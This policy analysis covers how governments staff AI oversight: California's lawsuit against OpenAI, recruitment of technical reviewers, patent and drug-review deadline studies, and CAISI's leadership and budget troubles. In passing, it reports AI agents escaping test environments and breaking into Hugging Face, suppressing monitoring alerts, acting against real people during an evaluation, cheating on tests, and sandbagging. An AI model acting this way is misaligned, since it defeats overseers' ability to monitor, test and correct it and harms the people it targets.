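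Some enforcement problems may have little to do with staff numbers. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported former officials' allegations that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. They also described "chaos" and micromanagement under Secretary Howard Lutnick. Former employees may have grievances, but if their allegations are right, the government had already found evidence of smuggling and the cases stalled afterwards. Posting more officers abroad would only have produced more unused evidence.

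### The state attorneys general

In both California and New York, the attorney general brings lawsuits under the state's frontier AI law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

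In both states, one office receives information about models and another goes to court. This arrangement can work if the emergency or financial officials recognise a suspicious report and pass it on quickly. But hiring more litigators won't help much if nobody in the office that receives reports can tell a serious incident from a trivial one.

The maximum penalties are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, where skipping a test saved $20 million, a single $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if the company were certain to receive it. Hiring more staff can make a penalty more likely but can't raise the legal maximum. For a large developer, bad publicity and a court order are likely to matter more than the penalty.

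Attorneys general have also started to use much older laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, calls it the first such case brought by a state.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, deals more directly with frontier models. It concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under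 public nuisance law. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The attorney general's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, of which the company had made only 27 public. An office with ordinary investigators and the power to demand answers can therefore uncover undisclosed incidents and bring a case quickly, even against one of the most advanced AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), had similarly advised the state to review its existing legal powers before assuming that it needed new ones for AI.

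The civil penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state is suing two OpenAI entities. If the court found that both entities committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. If it found that the company had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

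The suit reveals less about the state's technical ability, because others did most of the detecting. OpenAI announced the break-in itself on 21 July, and Hugging Face investigated its own systems. The complaint also draws on OpenAI's later publications, including its admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state did not need to test a model for any of this. A developer that published less and had no angry victim would have been much harder to catch. The figure of 80 also came from OpenAI, and checking whether it was complete would require searching the company's logs.

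California has not yet proved its allegations. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has met the same problem and that the state is singling it out. A court may have to decide what OpenAI's engineers should have expected from these models in July and which safeguards a careful laboratory would have had. OpenAI can call the people who built the test environment as witnesses. If nobody in the attorney general's office can respond to their testimony, the office will have to hire outside experts.

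## Why technical reviewers are scarce, and what less time per review does

California's lawyers would look for outside experts among the same people CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office try to recruit. Few people can test a frontier model and judge what the results mean, and AI companies can pay them several times what a government offers. An office without enough of these experts must either delay reviews or spend less time on each one. The closest evidence on what hurried reviewers miss comes from patent examiners, where it is fairly strong, and drug regulators, where it is disputed.

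### From access to findings

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the office and the developer on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they will have it, and who may see the results. The version matters a lot because the public one may refuse a dangerous request that the underlying model could answer. Lawyers write the agreement, but they need an engineer who knows what access to request.

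The office then chooses its tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, advises working backwards from particular ways a model could lead to harm, such as helping someone attack critical infrastructure. This takes a specialist who knows how such attacks happen, and often secret information about who might attempt them. The tests can easily leave gaps. For example, models' skills varied so much between areas of hacking that a low score in one area was weak evidence about the others.

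Building a test takes several kinds of expert. A chemist who writes an open-ended question must also write a marking guide precise enough for a language model to grade the answers, and experts must mark a sample by hand to check the model's grading. The score means little without a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or earlier models on the same task.

Testers must also draw out the model's full capabilities by rewording instructions, connecting it to software tools or training it further. UK AISI admitted that it was far from finding the most that a determined attacker could achieve. Skill in this work may be the hardest to hire for, since people learn it mainly by working with frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that develop them.

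Software runs most of the tests, but running them has become riskier as models have started to act as agents. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its tests, which takes engineers' time. Someone must also decide how much computing power to give an agent, because raising the limit changes the measured ability.

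Reviewers then have to interpret the results. An evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts of what an agent wrote and did, and each can run to dozens of pages, according to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI staff analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model look less able than it is. If each transcript were 24 pages long, one person reading a page a minute would need more than 2,500 hours to read them all, well over a year's work.

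Agents can also seem more capable than they are when they reach the right answer by exploiting a loophole in the test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported this kind of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Finally, someone has to write findings that a minister or commissioner can use. The writer needs to explain what the model can do that earlier ones could not, how likely it is that the testers missed something, and which safeguards might help. In 2024 UK AISI thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe, so a good report can't just give a pass or a fail. The writer has to understand the tests well enough to judge how far to rely on them.

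AI tools now speed up writing test code, marking answers and reading transcripts. They help less with negotiating access, choosing which dangers to test for and deciding what to tell a minister.

How long testing takes depends on what the testers find. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If they produced worrying results, staff would spend another one to two weeks on tests that needed manual work. The deepest assessments, which might include trials of how much a model helps human volunteers, could take several weeks.

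If the first two levels took two weeks each, they would use 28 of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Better tools have probably shortened the automated stage since then, but trials with volunteers are hard to speed up.

### What governments and companies pay

In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the top AI companies could easily get seven-figure pay packages, and a few got hundreds of millions of dollars. Salaries at UK AISI and in the US government fall in between, but much closer to the AI Office's.

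| Employer | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AISI | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements (roughly $88,000 to $196,000) |
| US government, general pay scale | Just under $200,000 at most |
| Leading AI companies | Often $1 million or more, usually including shares |

A $1 million pay package is about five times the federal maximum and more than eight times the top of the AI Office's range. Some agencies can use special powers to pay above the normal scales, but not by enough to close that gap.

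The comparison may exaggerate the problem a little. Shares can end up worth far less than the company estimated, and a typical evaluator wouldn't necessarily earn anything close to what star researchers do. The gap is also narrower for people who would otherwise work at a university, to whom the AI Office's salaries would look decent, according to Transformer. An office might do better recruiting researchers early in their careers than bidding for a company's senior engineers. But it would have to train them, which would make them more attractive to the companies.

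### What else puts people off, or draws them in

Slow hiring loses candidates who were willing to accept the pay. The Commission takes several months to recruit. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some applicants took other jobs while they waited.

AI Office staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many people in it preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. Both are public bodies, so company salaries can't explain those moves, but UK AISI's higher pay might.

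Security clearance requirements shrink the pool of technical reviewers in the US. The government rarely clears noncitizens, and many of the best AI researchers in the country are foreign. The background investigation can also add months to hiring. Clearance matters more now that Executive Order 14409 relies on classified tests to decide which models it covers.

Ethics rules also limit who can review a model. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so an engineer who joins the government with shares in an AI company may have to sell them or not review its models. Selling can be hard if the company is private. The rule is reasonable, since few people would trust a shareholder's favourable evaluation, but it can keep reviewers away from the models they know best.

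Some people take the job anyway. A government tester may see unreleased models from several rival companies, which hardly anyone in the industry can do, and may care more about preventing harm than about earning the most. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, told Transformer that freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it work like a start-up inside government. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, while the AI Office's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google. These few well-known hires don't show how many good candidates turned an office down. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so CAISI may find recruitment harder now that it has stopped publishing.

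### When the number of models doubles

A hypothetical example can show when a staff shortage begins to cause problems. Suppose an office has 12 reviewers and a full evaluation occupies six of them for four weeks. Each evaluation takes 24 person-weeks, or 960 hours at 40 hours a week. The office can evaluate two models at a time, so it finishes two every four weeks.

| New models every four weeks | If every model gets a full evaluation | If no model may wait |
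|---|---|---|
| 1 | No queue, six reviewers free | 960 hours per model |
| 2 | No queue, nobody free | 960 hours per model |
| 4 | Queue grows by 2 every four weeks | 480 hours per model |
| 8 | Queue grows by 6 every four weeks | 240 hours per model |

When the number of models first doubles, from one to two, each model still gets its 960 hours, but six reviewers are no longer free to build new tests. New tests are needed because old ones soon become too easy. UK AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. The evaluations could therefore get worse before any queue appeared.

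After the next doubling, the office has to either delay reviews or shorten them. If it insists on full evaluations, 26 models will be waiting after a year, and clearing them would take another year even if no more arrived. If it has to finish before each release, the time per model halves. A fixed 30-day window largely forces the office to shorten reviews, because a model that waits four weeks for a free team has two days left for testing. Even when the average workload is manageable, one model has to wait if three developers submit in the same week.

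For comparison, UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the institute's total as more than 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, or slightly more than one every four weeks.

The future number of reviews depends partly on what counts as a new model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observed that developers update their models almost weekly. If four companies each submitted one update a week, the 12 reviewers would have a combined 120 hours for each update. Ball concluded that regulators should oversee companies rather than individual models. An office could also limit retesting to models that have changed substantially, such as by being connected to new tools, but it would need someone who can tell which changes are substantial.

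More developers would also add to the load. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asked how the AI Office would divide its scarce resources if many more companies could build frontier models. Caputo expected more companies to be able to do so because the gains from larger training runs seemed to be fading. That premise is now dated, but more developers would strain the office whatever the reason.

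### Less time for each patent

American patent examiners get fewer hours per application each time they rise a grade. For AI inventions, an examiner at grade GS-7 got 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 got 23.4. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when the same expert has less time. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't generally receive easier ones.

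Patent examiners granted more patents as their time per application shrank. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, an examiner's grant rate rose by as much as 18.6 percentage points, against an overall average of 68%. After Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years in the job, the rise was about 10 points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions themselves and raised fewer obviousness objections, which take especially long to prepare.

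The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Some inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Among these inventors, those who got their American patent from a promoted examiner were less likely to get patents there. The foreign decisions matter because a higher grant rate alone could mean that senior examiners were better at recognising good inventions.

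Promotion to the top grades also lets examiners sign off their own decisions, so weaker supervision could explain part of the rise in grant rates. But grant rates also jumped at lower promotions, where supervision stayed the same. Within a grade, they eventually fell over time even though pay kept rising, so neither growing leniency with age nor higher pay fits the pattern well. The result is less certain for examiners who were promoted fastest, because they spent too little time in the lower grades to show the effect of experience alone.

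IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) includes the objection that nobody could rationally expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. That is true, but more time could still prevent some mistakes.

The direction of the errors probably carries over to AI better than their size. A patent examiner must grant a patent unless they can explain why the application should be refused, so running out of time favours the applicant. Voluntary model testing has a similar default, because the developer can release its model unless somebody finds a strong enough reason to stop. Hurried testers are therefore more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

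### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and in return set deadlines for its decisions. The agency had 12 months (later 10) for a standard review and six months for a priority one. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared the approval dates of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 with what happened to those drugs afterwards.

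From 1993 to 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the last two months before the review deadline as at other times in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Companies or regulators later withdrew the drugs approved in those two months about three times as often as others, and these drugs were two to seven times as likely to receive the most severe safety warning. They had not looked riskier beforehand on the measures the researchers checked, such as whether a drug was the first of its type.

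The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that an official said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison depends on relatively few drugs approved at other times.

With a different team and a longer run of data, Carpenter again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2011). But when Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they called clear errors in the data and added factors the earlier analysis had omitted, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA staff were among the critics and had a reputation to defend, but their objections concern data that other researchers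 can check. Whether legal deadlines made approved drugs less safe is therefore unsettled.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia, which suggests that officials were trying to finish pending work before a holiday.

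Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, and the pattern was stronger in Decembers that followed a slow year. The drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to take advantage of the rushes. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, so Cohen and colleagues also ran checks using American data on how widely drugs were used. Their rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year does not account for patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

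Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm from deadlines occurs in the last stages of a review, when officials deliberate and decide how to warn people about the risks. The equivalent stages in an AI evaluation are interpreting the results and writing the findings. A team could finish every automated test by the deadline and still not have time to discover that the agent had cheated.

### Losing the people who know the tests

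If two of the 12 reviewers in the example leave, the office loses a sixth of its staff and can no longer form two teams of six. It could run one full team and use the other four reviewers elsewhere, which would halve the number of models it evaluates at once. Or it could form two teams of five, but each evaluation would take almost 34 days and miss the 30-day window. If the two who left were the only biologists, the office could not run its biological tests properly.

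Hiring replacements takes months, and then the remaining experts have to train them. If four experts each spend one day a week on training, the office loses most of another full-time expert's work until the training ends.

Much of what an experienced reviewer knows is also hard to write down. They may remember which test questions are faulty, why the team set a danger threshold where it did, how a developer's previous model behaved, and who to call at the company when the new one does something strange. When the reviewer leaves, the code and transcripts remain, but a newcomer may need weeks to work out the reasons behind them.

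The patent data offer some support for the value of experience. Examiners who stayed at the top grade for nine years or more had a grant rate over five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade, perhaps because they had learned to find better grounds for refusing applications. Yet Frakes and Wasserman thought their findings challenged the common belief that keeping examiners longer is vital to patent quality. The Patent Office gives its senior examiners about half as much time per application, which can cancel out the benefit of what they have learned. An AI office could make the same mistake by assigning its best reviewers twice as many models. Experience probably also goes out of date faster in AI than in patents, so losing someone who has stopped keeping up may matter less.

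### How far AI can replace a reviewer's time

Testing offices already use AI for work that would otherwise need many more people. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre had tested too many models on too many tasks for staff to read every transcript, so it used language models to look for cheating. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that language models also often mark the answers in automated tests.

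UK AISI has released a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts worth a closer look, and another that stops a test once the result is precise enough. Its engineers have also used frontier models to search their own research platform for security mistakes.

AI could save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose that of the 24 person-weeks in the example, 15 go on building tests, running them and reading transcripts, and nine on access, choosing tests, judgement and writing. If AI cut the 15 weeks to three, each model would need 12 person-weeks, and the office could evaluate four models every four weeks instead of two. It could then keep up if releases doubled once more, but not if they doubled again. Even if the automated work took no human time, the other nine person-weeks would limit the office to about five models every four weeks.

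A capable model could also shorten those nine weeks by drafting a list of dangers or a report for a minister, but it is hard to know when to trust its work. A language model that marks another model's answers may miss errors that it would make itself, particularly if the same company made both models. A model under test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and UK AISI has run exercises comparing ten ways to detect it. Reviewers who use AI to read transcripts will therefore spend some of the time they save checking its work.

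Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind their capabilities. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. One of his examples is a set of new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check. Testers have no comparable proof that a model won't help someone build a weapon. They have to infer this from a limited set of attempts to get that help, and someone has to judge whether the attempts were good enough.

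AI tools will probably help most in offices that already have strong engineers, who can set up the tools, notice when they fail and use the time saved to build harder tests. An office with only one or two such engineers could produce far more results than before without being able to tell which are reliable.

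## The US testing centre from 2023 to 2026

CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but few staff, little money and, since July 2026, no permanent head. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The centre still had a director at the time, and he stayed for almost six more weeks, so the vacancy does not explain the order.

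### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House adviser, became its first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety and still held that job in July 2026. The institute reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute and its British counterpart also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first joint test by the two governments.

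Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". NIST, the centre's parent agency, was also short of permanent leaders. When it presented the change to its advisory committee on 10 June, seven of the eight officials on its slides held acting posts, including its director (NIST, 2025).

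The new centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), although many people had expected it to drop safety work and promote AI instead. It also took on more commercial aims, such as helping American AI spread abroad.

It is unclear how many people the centre lost in 2025. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives figures only for the whole agency and its main programmes. Posts in NIST's main research account fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, a cut of about 8%, while posts in AI rose from 81 to 93. The centre may still have shrunk, because the AI figures include other NIST teams and count empty posts.

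NIST had 81 AI posts in 2025 but staffing equivalent to only 67 full-time employees. It committed $38 million that year, although Congress had given it $51 million for AI. The AI programme as a whole seems to have lacked staff more than money, though a hiring freeze or a late budget could have produced the same figures.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. Axios and Transformer both reported that he held the job for four days. Transformer also reported that the White House had intervened, and that people attributed this partly to its hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon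 unrestricted use of its models. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. The change came just after Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, and while officials were working out how to respond.

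Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but the department's April announcement had called him the centre's next director and, at least in the part Mitchell quotes, mentioned no time limit. Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited reports that the White House had forced him out as well. If the official was right, CAISI had no permanent leader even under Fall, and staff who knew this had the same reasons to delay long projects as they would under any acting head.

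NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting director of CAISI. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had run NIST, an agency with more than 2,700 posts, for less than three weeks. The department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that Raman was still doing both jobs. The Vacancies Act doesn't cover the CAISI post, so the department has no legal deadline for filling it permanently.

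### Ten million dollars, or seventy

Reports of CAISI's budget vary widely because some describe the centre and others describe all of NIST's work on AI. For 2026 Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. ABC News uses the $10 million figure. The think tank IFP puts the budget at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre could spend over two years.

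| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | CAISI's share of the money Congress gave NIST for 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same share plus half of the two-year loan |
| $27 million | The administration's request for CAISI in 2027 |
| $56 million | All of NIST's AI work in 2026, in NIST's own budget tables |
| $70 million | What NIST planned to commit to that work in 2026, apparently including money left over from 2025 |
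| $73 million | The administration's request for all of NIST's AI work in 2027 |

The loan also explains most of a disagreement about how UK AISI's budget compares with CAISI's. ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. ABC News uses a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer uses $15 million, so both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

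NIST's budget doesn't give a separate headcount for CAISI. The 93 AI posts in 2026 are an upper limit on the centre's posts, and the true number is probably much lower. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing power or contracts. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the total.

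In spring 2026, the administration asked for a much bigger centre in 2027, with an extra $16 million and 34 more posts. Of these posts, 29 would be for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists. The scientists and engineers would earn about $144,000 or $169,000. Pay and benefits would account for about a third of the new money in the first year, partly because NIST assumed it would need time to fill the posts. Much of the rest would go on contracts, services and equipment.

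This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, so the administration does not seem to have been trying to underfund the centre at that point.

Congress has moved more cautiously. On 25 June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Transformer put the amount at $20 million, the most House rules allowed. An earlier draft of a broader bill had proposed $100 million. If the committee's bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

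### Seventeen tasks

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* groups them into six fields:

- research on AI security;
- evaluations for national security;
- analysis of global competition in AI;
- the science of measuring AI systems;
- coordination between federal agencies;
- voluntary standards.

Some of the tasks the plan sets out for CAISI could each occupy a whole office, such as creating security standards for AI data centres with other bodies. The plan also calls for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and test for cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

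IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all the tasks IFP examined, or $26 million for a reduced version that would run basic evaluations and leave out many secondary tasks. In the full version, developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, more than the centre's whole budget of $15 million. Divided evenly among the tasks, that budget would give each about $880,000 a year, enough for roughly two and a half technical employees at IFP's estimated cost per employee.

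IFP's estimate may be too high, because IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI. The estimate applies a single salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates the cost of the most senior engineers. It is also lowered by IFP's assumption that an evaluation will last for many years before it needs major changes. UK AISI's experience with hacking tests suggests that tests can become too easy for models much sooner. Even the reduced version would cost about $11 million more than CAISI had, and the administration's own request for 2027 was close to that version.

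The plan only recommends these tasks, so the centre can legally leave some undone. When it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacked the resources or its superiors no longer wanted the work done.

In December 2025 the centre was inviting engineers, biologists and cyber specialists to register their interest in working there. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams and said none was hiring. Raman may have wanted to leave hiring to a permanent director, but the centre may equally have run out of money or been waiting for the White House to reorganise it.

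### What the centre produced

| Period | Main public results |
|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; first experiments on hijacking AI agents |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | Evaluations of DeepSeek's Chinese models, including their political bias; research on agents that cheat in tests; draft guidance on automated evaluations |
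| April and May 2026 | An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro; testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| June to November 2026 | A preliminary assessment, with UK AISI, of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |

The centre also published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists it between the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

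This is a respectable amount of work for an office of perhaps 30 or 40 people. It also suggests that an office can keep working through a change of leader. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation appeared on 1 May, about a week after Fall took over, and Axios reported the wider testing agreements on 5 May. Career staff had presumably done most of that work before Fall arrived. The damage from a long vacancy could come later, when the office runs out of projects started under an earlier director.

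Public results understate what CAISI does, because it shares many findings only with companies and other agencies. But Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents they published with their newest models in summer 2026. CAISI may have found some that the companies or the government did not disclose.

Having a director did not give the centre much influence either. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question only days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Yet the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes a contest among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which nobody had to listen to the centre.

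### Why the public reports stopped

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

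The dates are strong evidence that the vacancy did not cause the halt in publishing. Fall was in charge when the halt began and did not resign until 20 July. The assessment of Kimi K3, which ended the halt, appeared that same month. Moonshot released the model only in the second half of July, so CAISI may well have published the assessment under an acting director. CAISI also had results to publish, because officials would have been unlikely to order it to stop issuing reports if it had been unable to write them.

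A lack of staff does not explain the change any better. In its budget document, written a few months earlier, NIST set a target of publishing four reports on frontier models in 2027 without extra money and eight with it. It asked for $5 million, partly to publish such evaluations. So before it changed its mind, the administration thought CAISI could produce public reports at its existing size and wanted more of them.

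Secrecy is a better explanation. The Journal's sources linked the order to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers might learn from a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers. The executive order had also just set up a classified process for measuring hacking abilities, and public reports could have revealed what the classified tests covered. The administration has since been secretive about the testing framework too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to give a non-profit group key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

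But secrecy doesn't explain which results CAISI left out. Its Kimi K3 assessment covered hacking, the most sensitive subject, and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that, according to press reports, CAISI had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study this and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Such findings seem unlikely to help an attacker. The centre may have left them out for lack of time, since the Kimi K3 assessment was only preliminary, or officials may have wanted to avoid annoying China. The public evidence doesn't show which.

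Officials also fought over who should test models. The Journal described the executive order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In a letter, Republican Senator Budd (2026) noted that the order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the classified tests. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publish "to the extent possible". Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and only copied in the Commerce Secretary, which suggests he knew that the White House, rather than the Commerce Department, would decide.

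Political direction therefore best explains the halt, with secrecy as at least part of the motive. The leadership gap may have contributed indirectly. According to Reuters, which relayed a report by The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months before October to manage CAISI jointly with the Commerce Department. That was roughly the same month that the department dropped Burns. An established director with allies in Congress might have resisted that arrangement, or at least argued for publishing a shortened version of each report. Fall had been in the job for about seven weeks. This is speculation, but an indirect effect is more plausible than the direct one that Khanna's letter implies by listing the vacancy and the missing reports together.

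### Moving towards the White House

In autumn 2026 the White House took a larger part in running the centre. On 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is to coordinate the government's work on AI, which overlaps with the coordination among agencies that CAISI had already been assigned.

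Eight days later, three senior CAISI officials were reported to be moving to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

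NIST's careers page lists the centre as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. If the press reports are right, its staff now also answer to superiors outside that official structure. Losing three people would also be a serious loss for an office this small, particularly if they included those who had kept it going through the changes of director.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The June halt is a strong precedent for the critics' fear, because Cairncross, who helped order it, is one of the two officials the three would report to. The public would now see a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, or cleared an unpopular one, only if those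 officials agreed.

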